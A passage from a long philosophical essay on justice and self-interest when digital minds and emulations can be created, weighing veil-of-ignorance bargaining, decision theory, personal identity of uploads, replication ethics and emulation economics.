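Parties who make that assumption will also take extreme risks. Thomas gives the example of reducing the chance of early extinction by one in a billion when 10²⁰ people might live if things go well. On plausible figures, the expected gain is ten times the welfare of everyone alive today. In the smaller example, suppose a plan would certainly kill the 100 humans but have a one-in-a-million chance of creating 100 billion minds, each with a welfare of 1. Its expected total welfare is 100,000, so the 15,100 parties, joined by all the extra possible minds, would prefer it to anything in the table. An agent following updateless decision theory might make the same choice if it set aside the knowledge that it exists.

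If the possible people followed maximin instead, they could not choose among the four outcomes, because in each one somebody gets 0, either by never being created or by being killed.

Rawls had in mind parties who can form and revise their own idea of a good life and who have a sense of justice. A human emulation would qualify, but a very simple mind that felt only pleasure would not, even though it would have welfare.

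### Objections to seating possible people

If the 15,100 parties behind the veil chose to have no digital minds, more than 99 per cent of them would have chosen rules for a world in which they never exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen think this arguably goes against the theory's core idea, that people choose the rules they live under.

Derek Parfit objects in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the parties would have to suppose that, in the actual history of the world, they might turn out never to exist. He argues that nobody can coherently suppose this, although a person can imagine a different history in which they were never born. If he is right, there is no answer to what it would be rational for the parties to choose on that supposition.

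Someone could try to avoid Parfit's objection by replacing the parties with trustees, as Thomas does with his guardian angels. Each angel certainly exists, and is unsure only about which possible person it is looking after. But it still has to compare living with never existing on that person's behalf, which may not be possible.

80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* raises the question of whether the world wars were better for the many children of the baby boom that followed who would never have been born without them. *Possible People* assumes that it can't be better for anyone to be caused to exist, while granting that this is controversial. If existing were better for someone, never existing would have to be worse for them, and nothing can be worse for a person who never exists. On this view, the second and third rows of the table are meaningless, because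 no number can represent never existing.

Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, allowed that a good life can benefit the person who has it even if never existing would not have been worse for them. This might let someone count what each outcome gives to the people in it without treating people who are never created as victims. But it doesn't obviously help a party behind the veil, who has to decide how much of her existing welfare to risk for a better chance of existing at all. Like P-efficiency, that decision requires an exchange rate between welfare and the chance of existing, which Parfit's claim doesn't supply.

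The pool of 15,000 is also artificial, since far more minds are possible than any society could create. A larger pool would not change the ranking of the four outcomes, as long as it were finite and never existing were assigned a value of 0. But each party's chance of existing would approach zero as the pool grew, and if the pool were infinite, an equal chance of being each possible person would have to be zero.

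### The first-generation problem

Limiting the veil to people who actually exist avoids these comparisons, but the parties' decision affects who those people are. In *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen points out that how much each generation saves determines how many people will ever live, or which ones. He thinks philosophers must address this before they can work out how much any generation ought to save.

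Gustafsson and Mogensen show the problem with a first generation that can either save for a second generation or save nothing and have no descendants. Suppose, for illustration, that the first generation has a welfare of 10 if it saves nothing and 9 if it saves, and that saving gives the second generation a welfare of 20. People who don't know which generation they belong to can still reason that they must be the first. They can't bring about their own non-existence, and the second generation will exist only if they choose saving, so they can't be the second generation. Each of them then prefers 10 to 9, and they choose to save nothing and die out, even though saving would give an average welfare of 14.5.

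The same reasoning would make the veil ineffective in the main example. If the parties believe their choice determines whether anyone creates digital minds, they can infer that they are not digital minds. They then choose addition, as the 100 humans did when they knew who they were.

Rawls, following Jane English, had tried to secure saving by adding the condition that the parties must choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Gustafsson and Mogensen find this ad hoc. Another problem is that someone who is glad to be alive might want her ancestors to have followed whatever peculiar pattern of saving led to her birth, and nobody thinks this makes the pattern just. The condition also doesn't help with the first generation, which has no predecessors.

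Someone might object that the parties should not be offered an option that reveals who they are, because the veil is meant to keep them from knowing. Gustafsson and Mogensen answer that the veil should hide only what distinguishes a party from other people. If the parties choose to have no descendants, everyone who ever lives is in the first generation, so knowing this gives nobody an advantage. Others object that there was never a first generation, because humans evolved gradually. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that a boundary can exist even if it is vague, and that a theory of justice should cover worlds with a first generation even if ours had none. This second objection is weak for digital minds, because somebody will create the first one.

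They also reject trustees, because in Rawls's theory the people who cooperate are supposed to agree on the terms themselves. Also, if a trustee can represent only someone who exists, and her choice doesn't affect whom she represents, she can infer that she represents a member of the first generation.

### Treating the choice as evidence

Gustafsson and Mogensen trace the problem to the assumption that the parties cause the rules to take effect. They replace it with what they call the Evidential View, in which the parties treat their agreement only as evidence about which rules their society has.

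For this to give the parties a reason to choose anything, they must follow evidential decision theory. Roughly, this theory recommends the option that you would be most pleased to learn you will choose. Causal decision theory recommends the option that you expect to cause the best results. Suppose that a gene makes people both fond of crosswords and long-lived. Starting a crossword doesn't lengthen your life, but it is good news about your genes, and only the evidential theory counts that in its favour. Let each *k* be a complete hypothesis about how outcomes depend on your actions. The two theories then assign an action *a* these values:

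Evidential: Σ *P*(*k* | *a*) × *u*(*k* and *a*)

Causal: Σ *P*(*k*) × *u*(*k* and *a*)

The evidential theory differs from the causal theory only in using the probability of each hypothesis given that you choose *a*. Parties who followed the causal theory and believed that their choice caused nothing would have no preference between principles.

On the Evidential View, the parties can no longer infer that they are the first generation, because they don't believe that anyone's existence depends on their choice. They also can't infer that they are not the second generation from the fact that their choice is evidence about whether that generation exists, but not about whether they themselves exist. That would be the same fallacy as concluding that a masked man is not your father because you know who your father is and don't know who the masked man is. If the parties choose saving, they learn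 that there probably is a second generation, and they may be in it. In the example with figures, they are glad to learn this, because the second generation has a welfare of 20.

The view also explains why selfish people would save even if they knew that they all belonged to one generation. Under the theory, the parties assume that everyone, including people in the past, complies with the principles they choose. By choosing a principle that requires saving, they get evidence that earlier generations saved for them. They already know that they are alive, so their choice doesn't depend on whatever odd events led to their births.

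An assembly of everyone who ever lives, which Rawls thought too fantastic, is now at least coherent. The members can learn something from their choice about how many of them there are, but their choice can't remove anyone. But the result depends on a decision theory that many philosophers reject. The assumption that the members believe they cause nothing is also somewhat ad hoc, though it solves several problems that Rawls and English needed separate devices for.

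### Which average the parties would maximise

When chance helps to determine who exists, there is more than one way to average welfare. Gustafsson and Mogensen illustrate this with generations of equal size. If the first generation doesn't save, it has a welfare of 5 and no successors. If it saves, it has a welfare of 1, and there is a 50% chance that a second generation will exist with a welfare of 13. For someone who doesn't know which generation she belongs to, the value of saving depends on how she takes the average.

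One method gives each generation equal weight, however unlikely it is to exist, and uses its expected welfare if it exists. This makes saving worth (1 + 13)/2 = 7. A second method gives equal weight to the three possible positions: first generation with a successor, second generation, and first generation without a successor. This makes saving worth (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5. A third method averages welfare within each final outcome and weights each average by the outcome's probability, which makes saving worth (7 + 1)/2 = 4. So saving is better than not saving on the first method, equally good on the second and worse on the third.

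The first method strangely implies that making a good life more likely has no value if that life was already possible. Gustafsson and Mogensen also show that the method leads people to defeat their own aims over time. Suppose the first generation can act now and have a welfare of 2 if a fair coin lands heads and 10 if it lands tails. If it waits, it will have a welfare of 11 on tails. On heads, it will then choose between a welfare of 3 with no successors and a welfare of 7 with a second generation at 1.

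After heads, the method favours having a second generation, because the average of 7 and 1 is 4, which is more than the 3 the first generation would get without successors. The parties foresee this, so they value waiting at only 5 (the average of 9 for the first generation and 1 for the second). Acting now is worth 6, so they act now and get 2 or 10. If they had waited and then had no successors, the same people would have got 3 or 11, which is 1 more however the coin lands.

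The second method has the same defect. Gustafsson and Mogensen show that, in a similar case, it leads the parties to accept 1 or 17 when they could have had 2 or 18. Counting positions equally also makes worlds with more people more probable. A party who saves would think it two-thirds likely that a fair coin had produced a second generation. In a related puzzle, Sleeping Beauty, followers of evidential decision theory who reason this way can be led to accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. This result doesn't carry over directly, because the bets are offered to one person on different days and the generations are different people, but Gustafsson and Mogensen find it worrying.

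The third method, maximising expected average welfare, doesn't lead people to defeat their own aims over time, and Gustafsson and Mogensen conclude that the parties would choose it. They assume that the parties care only about their own welfare, assign definite probabilities, maximise evidential expected utility, and reject any plan if another would make all the same people better off whatever happens.

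Surprisingly, the third method can select an option that gives each generation, if it exists, a lower expected payoff. Suppose one option gives the first generation 6 and the second generation 2 for certain. In the other, a coin toss decides whether both generations exist and have 1 each, or only the first exists and has 9. The expected average is 4 for the first option and 5 for the second, so the method selects the second. Yet each generation, if it exists, can expect more from the first option: 6 instead of 5, and 2 instead of 1. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that the parties have little reason to care about this, because choosing the second option raises their chance of being in the better-off first generation from a half to three-quarters.

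Thomas would choose differently. He dislikes average utilitarianism, but argues that anyone who accepts it should maximise expected total welfare divided by expected population, which is the second method. His two principles rule out the expected average, which he calls the naive version. In the case with the coin, his rule gives 4 for the first option and about 3.7 for the second. Each rule violates a principle that supporters of the other rely on, and the dispute matters whenever it is uncertain who will exist. The four outcomes in the main example involve no chance, so all three methods give the same average there.

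### What the average implies for digital minds

When each digital mind has a welfare of 1, people behind this veil would reject adding the digital minds, because each person would have a 29 in 30 chance of being one of those poor minds instead of one of the humans who gain from their work. The existing people, bargaining for themselves, would accept the addition.

The ranking changes if digital minds can live better on the same resources. The next table varies only the welfare that a digital mind gets from 1 unit, so the humans' shares stay the same.

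| Welfare of each digital mind | No digital minds | Addition | Impoverishment | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 10 | 11.97 | 11.93 | 11.92 |
| 20 | 10 | 19.70 | 19.873 | 19.868 |
| 200 | 10 | 193.70 | 198.673 | 198.675 |

The parties prefer addition to having no digital minds once each digital mind's welfare is above about 9.97. They prefer impoverishment when it is above 13.5, and replacement when it is above 151. At a welfare of 20, they choose mass production and leave the humans with a tenth of their current welfare, because each party has a 149 in 150 chance of being a digital mind.

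They could do slightly better than impoverishment at that level. If they can choose any equal share for the humans, the average is highest when each human gets about 18 units, which gives a welfare of 4.2. That keeps the humans alive but still takes away more than half of the welfare that a veto would protect.

People who have already died also affect the result, since the average covers everyone who ever lives. Suppose each digital mind again has a welfare of 1, but 9,900 people lived and died before the choice, with an average welfare of 0. The averages are then 0.10 without digital minds, 0.31 for addition, 0.602 for impoverishment and 0.600 for replacement. The same digital lives lowered the average in the earlier example, and they raise it here only because past people had low welfare. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection to average utilitarianism, because it seems absurd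 that the welfare of the ancient Egyptians should bear on whether to have a child today.

Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that such objections rest on ethical intuitions, which don't matter to parties who want only to do well for themselves. They grant that the objections might still count against the whole idea of deriving justice from a veil of ignorance, and that seems the right use for them. If a method of choosing rules makes the fate of 100 living people depend on how happy the dead were, it isn't any more acceptable just because the parties don't care.

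Maximin would protect existing people much better. If no digital minds are created, nobody has a welfare below 10. So if the parties were confined to the people alive from now on and followed maximin, they would never choose an outcome in which any human had less than 10. If digital minds had a welfare of 20, the humans would be the worst off in every outcome that includes both, and the parties would choose addition because it gives the humans 11.

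However, Rawls declined to use maximin between generations. The first generation is the poorest and nobody can save on its behalf, so he thought maximin would forbid any saving. The humans in the example are in a similar position, since they must give something up so that richer successors can exist. If maximin is too protective of the first generation in Rawls's case, its defenders need to explain why it isn't too protective of the humans here. They could point out that Rawls's first generation was asked to save, while these humans might be reduced to the minimum or killed.

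Existing people could also reject the veil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Robert Nozick, who thought people have property rights before any social agreement, so a fair starting point can't ignore what they own. On that view, the 100 humans may keep their 10,000 units. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. Rawls meant the agreement only to help people work out what their own convictions about fairness require, not to create new obligations. A purely selfish human has no such convictions, and once she knows she is human, she has no reason to give up her veto.

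## Whether a copy of oneself counts in one's self-interest

A veto protects a self-interested person's future only if she knows which future lives are hers. The refusal argument rests on the assumption that every digital mind is a stranger to her. But if engineers make the digital minds by scanning the 100 existing people, each of the 15,000 minds in the replacement outcome starts out with the memories, tastes and plans of one of the bargainers. A woman considering replacement then has to decide whether she would die or survive as 150 digital copies.

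In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) separates two questions about survival, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. To address the first, he imagines tiny machines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time, each behaving exactly as its neuron did. The person would act and talk as before. If she lost consciousness, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced, which seems very unlikely, or fade while she kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that she would stay conscious throughout, and therefore that a full upload would be conscious too. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do, and it doesn't settle whether the upload would be the same person.

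### A copy as another person

Chalmers uses the case of a twin who matches you molecule for molecule to show that having the same organisation as someone is not enough to be that person. If someone kills the twin, you survive, and if someone kills you, you are still dead, though the twin's survival is some consolation.

He then considers uploading that leaves Dave's brain and body unharmed and creates a digital version, DigiDave. It is natural to think that the biological Dave keeps the house and the friends because he is Dave, and that DigiDave is somebody new. If so, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn DigiDave into Dave. On this argument, uploading that destroys the brain kills the person and leaves a digital twin.

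One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. On this view, Dave survives as the biological Dave if the biological Dave is alive, and as DigiDave if he isn't. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on what happens to somebody else. The reply also helps little with replacement, in which 150 copies would be equally close. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people can survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before trying it.

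Whether a copy counts as oneself might depend on how it is made. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends the view that a person could survive the gradual replacement of neurons but not a process that scans the brain and builds a copy. Weber is responding to Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who argue that the two methods are equivalent. Replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days. We can imagine speeding this up in small steps until every neuron is replaced at once, which is hard to distinguish from building a copy on the spot. Wiley and Koene think no speed in this range could plausibly mark the difference between life and death.

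Weber answers that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects. A car survives a long series of repairs, but if mechanics threw away all its parts in one day and assembled the same model from new ones, the owner would get a new car. He explains this by what he calls immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. Gradual replacement preserves much of this causal connection, which sudden replacement mostly or entirely destroys. If he is right, a selfish person could agree to become digital by gradual replacement and still regard every copy made from her afterwards as somebody else.

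### A copy as a continuation

The best-known argument that a copy could be as good as survival comes from a surgical case, which Noonan (2023) describes in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*. Surgeons move Brown's brain into Robinson's skull, and the man who wakes up has Brown's memories and character. Most modern philosophers find it undeniable that he is Brown. If the surgeons had moved only half of the brain and destroyed the rest, he would still seem to be Brown, provided that half worked well enough.

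Now suppose the surgeons put each half of Brown's brain into a different head. Two people wake up, and both remember being Brown. They can't both be him, since they are two people, and neither has a better claim than the other. According to one standard theory, Brown has therefore ceased to exist. Yet he would have survived if the surgeons had destroyed one of the halves. It would be bizarre for Brown to pay them to do that, because it would add nothing to the life of the man who woke up.

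Parfit concluded that people have reason to care about whether someone in the future continues their psychology, rather than about identity itself. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives Parfit's two components of this psychological relation. Connectedness consists of direct psychological links between earlier and later states, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A man who no longer remembers being six may be continuous with that child because he remembers being twenty, and at twenty he remembered being six. If a person were scanned and emulated a thousand times, each emulation could have both relations to that person.

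Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives as a functionally identical copy. Shulman reports a 2009 survey about Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers surveyed thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively side with survival in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) and compare emulation to waking from a coma.

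If they are right, uploading could appeal to a selfish person even without copies. Someone who expected to survive the move could spend her 121 units on running faster, and would prefer that to a human life with a welfare of 11. She would still refuse replacement if she cared about only one continuation, because as one of the 150 minds she would have a welfare of 1 instead of 0, while refusing would give her 10.

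Other philosophers avoid Parfit's conclusion by arguing that two people shared Brown's body all along and the surgeons merely separated them. On this multiple occupancy view, nobody dies, and each person can still care about his own future in the ordinary way.

Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, point out an awkward consequence of the multiple occupancy view. Six diners are about to divide a pie equally when one of them announces that doctors will split her into 100 people next week. On this view, 100 people are already sitting in her chair and will all enjoy whatever she eats. The other five diners would lose 160 points of enjoyment by giving up their slices, while her 100 occupants would gain 3,100 between them. Anyone who wants to maximise people's total enjoyment should therefore give her the whole pie. A bargaining rule that gave every occupant a separate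 claim would have a similar defect, since a person could strengthen her position by arranging to be copied later.

### Connection that comes in degrees

On Parfit's view, a future self can fall somewhere between being fully you and being a stranger. Briggs and Nolan discuss the philosopher David Lewis's case of Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and changes at the ordinary human rate. None of his memories, ambitions or character traits last more than 137 years. At 200, he is no more like the 63-year-old he once was than he is like anyone else, though a continuous chain links the two.

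Emulations could reach this point quickly. At 260 times human speed, the figure Hanson calculated, a copy would live through 137 years in a little over six months. If the source's concern for the copy follows psychological connection, then on the day of the scan she might care about it almost as much as about herself, and by the following year hardly at all.

### How much weight changes the vote

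Suppose each of the 100 people is the source of an equal share of the digital minds and gives each copy's welfare *a* times the weight she gives her own. If *a* is 0, she gives copies no weight, as with strangers, and if it is 1, a copy's welfare matters to her as much as her own. Each person is the source of 29 copies under addition, 149 under impoverishment and 150 under replacement, all with a welfare of 1. The outcomes are therefore worth 11 + 29*a*, 1 + 149*a* and 150*a* to her, respectively.

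She prefers impoverishment to addition when

1 + 149*a* > 11 + 29*a*,

which means that 120*a* > 10, so *a* must be greater than 1/12. She gives up 10 points of her own welfare and gets 120 more copies. Replacement is better for her than addition when

150*a* > 11 + 29*a*,

which means that 121*a* > 11, so *a* must be greater than 1/11.

| Weight on each copy | No digital minds | Addition | Impoverishment | Replacement |
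|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/20 | 10 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 1/12 | 10 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| 1/11 | 10 | 13.6 | 14.5 | 13.6 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 25.5 | 75.5 | 75 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 150 | 150 |

The thresholds are higher here than for people who care about every digital mind, because each bargainer values only her own copies. They are still low for anyone who regards a copy as a continuation of herself. If all 100 people give their own copies a weight of 1/10, they all vote for impoverishment over addition, so the veto protects nobody.

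Replacement cannot beat impoverishment while *a* is below 1, because it exchanges the original's welfare of 1 for one more copy worth *a*. But if a digital mind can run on half a unit, each person would have 298 copies under impoverishment and 300 under replacement. She would then choose to die for the two extra copies if *a* were more than 1/2.

If the bargainers can choose other divisions, they start moving towards impoverishment at a lower value of *a*. Under addition, the last of a person's 121 units is worth about 1/22 of a point to her, so she would rather spend it on a copy if *a* is higher than that. At a weight of 1/10, she would keep 25 units for herself and run 125 copies, which is worth 17.5 to her, compared with 15.9 for impoverishment. As before, nobody can veto what she does with her own units.

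The result could reverse if a copy's connection to its source fades over time. Suppose a copy's weight starts at 1 and falls in a straight line to 0 over 137 years of its own experience, and its welfare is spread evenly over its life. Its average weight falls below 1/12 once it has lived for 822 years, which takes a little over three calendar years at 260 times human speed. A source who expected her copies to run longer than that would prefer addition again.

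### Whether more copies are better for their source

The calculation assumes that a person's copies benefit her in proportion to their number. Someone can reject this assumption and still accept that a copy continues her life. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2017) notes that Parfit listed doubling the years to be lived as a possible reason to prefer division to ordinary survival. Yet Parfit concluded that division was only "about as good as ordinary survival", slightly better for some people and slightly worse for others. He didn't explain why twice as many years should matter so little.

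If one good continuation is about as good as two, a person should care mainly about how well her continuations live. The original has a welfare of 11 under addition, while nobody who continues her life has more than 1 under impoverishment. She would therefore refuse impoverishment, even though she regards a copy as no worse than survival. To agree to it, she would also have to believe that many continuations with low welfare can add up to more than one with high welfare.

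That belief has consequences that many people would find hard to accept in their own case. Briggs and Nolan imagine a hospital machine that splits a dying patient into two people, who each live as long as the patient would have and are slightly more than half as well off. Suppose the patient starts with a welfare of 10 and each split leaves both people with 55 per cent of the previous level. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 people with a welfare of about 0.025 each, and the total has risen from 10 to about 26. Someone who gave every continuation full weight would ask for the treatment, although everyone who came out of it would be worse off than the patient would have been without it.

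Averaging over continuations avoids this result. The average is highest without digital minds, as it is behind the veil of ignorance, so a person who averaged would refuse even addition if the copies were hers, though she would gladly accept it if they were somebody else's.

But averaging also has a problem, shown by a case from Jacob Ross that Noonan discusses. A man who has known nothing but torture can either remain one person and be tortured for ten more years, or divide into two people, one of whom is tortured for ten years and the other for nine. Dividing lowers the average from 10 years to 9.5, yet it seems absurd to say that he has an important reason to divide. Ross adds a coin toss to decide which of the two suffers for only nine years, and argues that people who believe in multiple occupancy must then prefer division, since each occupant can expect 9.5 years. Noonan disagrees,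 arguing that if the man divides, there were two people all along, and the choice has only added a second person whose life is not worth living.

So neither summing nor averaging is a reliable guide to self-interest when people can divide. The threshold of 1/12 is correct for a person who sums, but there is no threshold for someone who averages or who cares only about her best continuation.

### Whether a repeated life counts twice

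Kent raises a further question about number, for total utilitarians as well as selfish people. In his thought experiment, Alice and several others are 21 and dying of a disease that has spared their brains. Programmers have time to scan them. They can then either run the rest of Alice's life *N* times, simultaneously or in sequence, or run one life for each of *N* different people. The computers are sealed off from the world, and every run of Alice's life is identical, down to the outcomes of chance events.

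If each life has value *V*, running Alice *N* times and running *N* different people are both worth *NV*, and the programmers should repeat Alice because scanning one person is cheaper than scanning *N*. Kent doubts this. He uses "replication futility" for the view that the repeats add nothing to the first run, and "replication inferiority" for the weaker view that *N* runs of Alice are worth less than *N* different lives. He finds it hard to escape the thought that creating a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than creating one with a billion different people. He himself might be happy to be promised an extra year as an emulation, but any gratitude for exact repeats of that year would be muted at best.

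Diminishing value is usually explained by satiety: an eleventh orange is worth less than the first because the eater has had enough oranges. That explanation doesn't apply here, because no Alice knows about the others and nobody outside meets any of them. Kent suggests that part of the intuition may be about fairness, since it seems unjust to give Alice *N* lives and everyone else none.

Replication futility, the view that exact repeats of a life add no value, would greatly weaken the case for mass production. Suppose the copies of each of the 100 people all lived exactly the same life. On this view, total welfare would be 1,200 under addition, 1,000 with no digital minds, 200 under impoverishment and 100 under replacement. A selfish person who gave her copies full weight would value addition at 12 and impoverishment at 2.

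In practice, copies who designed solar panels and copies who drove mining robots would soon have different lives. Kent argues that small differences are not enough to restore full value. It would be strange if a glitch that briefly changed the shade of one pixel in one Alice's visual field made her life count as a whole extra life. He also imagines an AI system that maximises the number of emulated lives, and it would get around a rule against exact repeats by making trivial variations. Suppose each further copy of a person counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before. For a source with a weight of 1, the 149 copies in impoverishment are then worth about 10 in total, and the outcome is worth 11, compared with about 20.5 for addition.

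Kent recognises that discounting similar lives is dangerous. A measure of similarity that applied to emulations might also apply to people now alive, so that a crowd of doctors and lawyers with similar habits would count for less than a more varied crowd. One could declare all existing humans different enough to count fully, but that would leave open whether sheep, ants and future minds are too.

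Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would do no harm, and torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. Current evidence suggests that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably already exists somewhere. If identical brains shared one experience, nobody could then cause any new pain or pleasure, a conclusion Bostrom thinks we should surely reject. He adds that the number of experiences is a separate question from personal identity, since one person might have two identical experiences at once.

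Kent raises the difficulty that someone could count a single computer as two by imagining each wire divided lengthwise. Bostrom considers the same case and holds that an imaginary line changes nothing. If engineers put real insulation along the line in every component, the halves can compute different things when given different inputs, and he then counts two minds. Moving the halves apart afterwards does not change the count. If the insulation is unreliable or partial, Bostrom thinks there can sometimes be a fractional number of identical experiences.

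His argument doesn't refute replication futility, because someone could agree that there are two experiences and deny that the second adds value. But it is much harder to deny that a second experience of pain makes things worse. Someone indifferent to a second identical happy year might still be horrified by a second identical year of torture, and under a rule that discounted both, mistreating many copies would count as little worse than mistreating one.

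### Groups that treat a copy's death lightly

So far, how much a copy counts has depended on each person's own view. Hanson expects economic pressure to shape those views. In *Ems Like Alters?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he predicts that employers will make millions of cheap copies of each expensively trained emulation and remove them from their hardware when the training becomes obsolete. He expects close copies to form clans, and clans to adopt whatever attitudes make them most productive. If ending a copy's life when convenient is profitable, he expects the clans that don't mind doing so to prevail.

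Hanson's evidence is that people have adapted their morality to circumstances before. Poor societies have accepted killing unproductive slaves and old people, and he thinks richer societies can be more squeamish. He also compares copies to alters, the personalities of someone with multiple personalities. Alters seem to have their own beliefs, values and memories, yet he says the public accepts treatment meant to get rid of them as quickly as possible. This comparison is weaker evidence than the history, because many people may accept such treatment because they doubt that an alter is a separate person, while a copy running on its own hardware could keep living if nobody switched it off. Even if Hanson is right about what clans will come to believe, he explains the belief by its profitability, which is no reason to think it true.

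Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Human workers get tired, bored and distracted, and they sleep. A superorganism could profit by avoiding these limits. It would save a member's state at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times over for jobs that take less than an hour. One computer running hour-long jobs around the clock would delete 8,760 copies a year. Members of a superorganism would cooperate with this, but emulations who cared about their own survival would try to escape.

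Experiments would also take fewer resources if copies could be deleted. A group could teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the one that learned best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, although most changes would probably leave the subjects impaired or mentally ill. Copies could also agree to be deleted after a fixed time, before their experiences changed their loyalties, so that the group could trust any number of them to want the same things.

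In an unregulated market where wages had fallen to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other emulations for hardware. If superorganisms start as 1 per cent of emulations and grow by 10 per cent more than the others in each round of copying, they become the majority after 49 rounds. Shulman thinks regulation could prevent this in one country, but rival countries might gain economic and military power by allowing it. He imagines a war in which the attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. That would be a disaster for people who value their own lives, but no worse than ordinary deletion for a superorganism that could soon replace its dead.

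Some members might accept deletion because they regard it as no worse than waking up with no memory of the night before, since a copy saved the previous evening would carry on. Others might think that deletion is death and accept it anyway, as a soldier might for her country. The comparison with a forgotten night is less reassuring for the copy being deleted than for its source. The person who wakes up is a continuation of the one who went out in the evening, but nothing continues from the hours in between. A copy facing deletion leaves behind only copies that share an ancestor with it, whereas the survey about the teletransporter, as Shulman notes, concerned a person's descendants, meaning copies that continue from that person.

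A person who is copied might try to make her copies care about each other, even if she had no such concern at first. If she cares equally about two future copies, she will want each to care about the other as much as itself, since neither will then take a small gain that causes the other a large loss. Shulman expects groups to use training to strengthen such motives.

### Consent to being copied

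Consent usually protects people because the person who agrees to a job also has to do it. It may not protect copies, even if everyone who was copied freely agreed to the terms. A person who gives no weight to her copies' welfare (*a* = 0) can agree to be copied and leave the work to them. As long as the payment makes her better off, she has no selfish reason to ask how they will live.

A copy of someone who signed a contract remembers signing it. If the copy is the same person, it arguably consented to the terms, but if it is a new person, it only remembers someone else's consent. The person who signs assumes the copy will be someone else when she decides that the terms won't affect her, while an employer that holds the copy to the contract assumes it is the same person who signed.

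If everyone supplied an equal share of the digital minds, identifying even slightly with one's copies would prevent the worst terms. In the earlier case of cruelty, each human gets 131 units and each digital mind has a welfare of −5. A person with 29 copies prefers addition to cruelty if she gives each copy's welfare more than about 1/390 of the weight she gives her own.

But the sources don't have to be representative. All 2,900 minds could be copies of one person, and then 1 per cent of the humans would be the source of nearly 97 per cent of the population. A person with a weight of 1/1,000 would lose 14.5 points by letting 2,900 copies of herself live at −5, so she would need about 600 units to be as well off as with no deal. A person with a weight of 0 would need only the 100 she already has. Anyone looking for the source who needs the fewest units will choose the second person. The other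 99 humans might care deeply about their own copies and still vote for the deal, because none of the copies would be theirs.

If a person doesn't identify with her copies, they would probably share her attitude, and some of them would agree to further copying on equally poor terms. But they would make bad members of a superorganism, because each would care about its own survival and resist deletion. An employer who wanted short-lived workers would therefore look for people who identified strongly with their group of copies. People who didn't identify with their copies at all could be used by an employer who wanted to impose long, miserable lives. People between these extremes would refuse both kinds of contract, and could end up with very few copies in the population.

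Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent, but they don't think consent is enough. Developers might engineer a mind to agree, or one unusually compliant individual might copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited underclass. They propose that people try to avoid creating any mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. In the example, that condition would exclude the lives at −5, no matter who consented to them, but would still allow addition, where every copy has a life worth living.

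## Whether the agreement would last

Suppose the 100 people agree on addition and carry it out. Each of them has a welfare of 11, one point more than without an agreement. They would lose much more than a point if the arrangement broke down, so a self-interested person would want to know beforehand how that might happen. Somebody might make more copies than the terms allow. The digital minds might demand new terms. The humans might decide the terms are unjust and change them voluntarily.

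### Making more copies than agreed

Digital minds can multiply so fast that a small breach becomes a large one within months. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says an economy of emulations might double every month. At that rate, one copy would become 16,384 after 14 months, more than the 15,000 minds the example's resources can support.

A selfish person could gain by making extra copies that take work from other people's minds, even though the 2,901st mind adds nothing to the 5,000 units that digital labour brings in. Suppose all working minds share the 5,000 units equally, and creators keep whatever their minds earn beyond the 1 unit each needs to run. When every creator has 29 minds, each creator gains 21 units. If one of them secretly made 918 minds while the others kept to 29, she would gain 293 units and reach a welfare of 19.8. Everyone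 else's welfare would fall to about 10.5.

The others would then have reason to do the same. They would stop at about 4,950 minds, when nobody could gain by adding one more, and each human would have 100.5 units. Nearly all the gain from adding minds would have been used to run surplus workers. Even so, nobody's welfare would fall below 10, because everyone's original 100 units are safe. People who earn their units by working are in a much weaker position.

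### How far wages could fall

A few people like Hanson's contract lawyer can bring down pay in a whole trade by copying themselves. In the interview with io9, he lists what would make up the wage for each kind of job once people can build hardware quickly. In symbols,

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *c*,

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one mind, *T* is the cost of training a mind for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies that share this cost, and *c* is whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Suppose that hardware costs 1 unit, training costs 1,000 and *c* is negligible. If there are ten copies, the wage is 101 units. If there are 10,000, it is 1.1.

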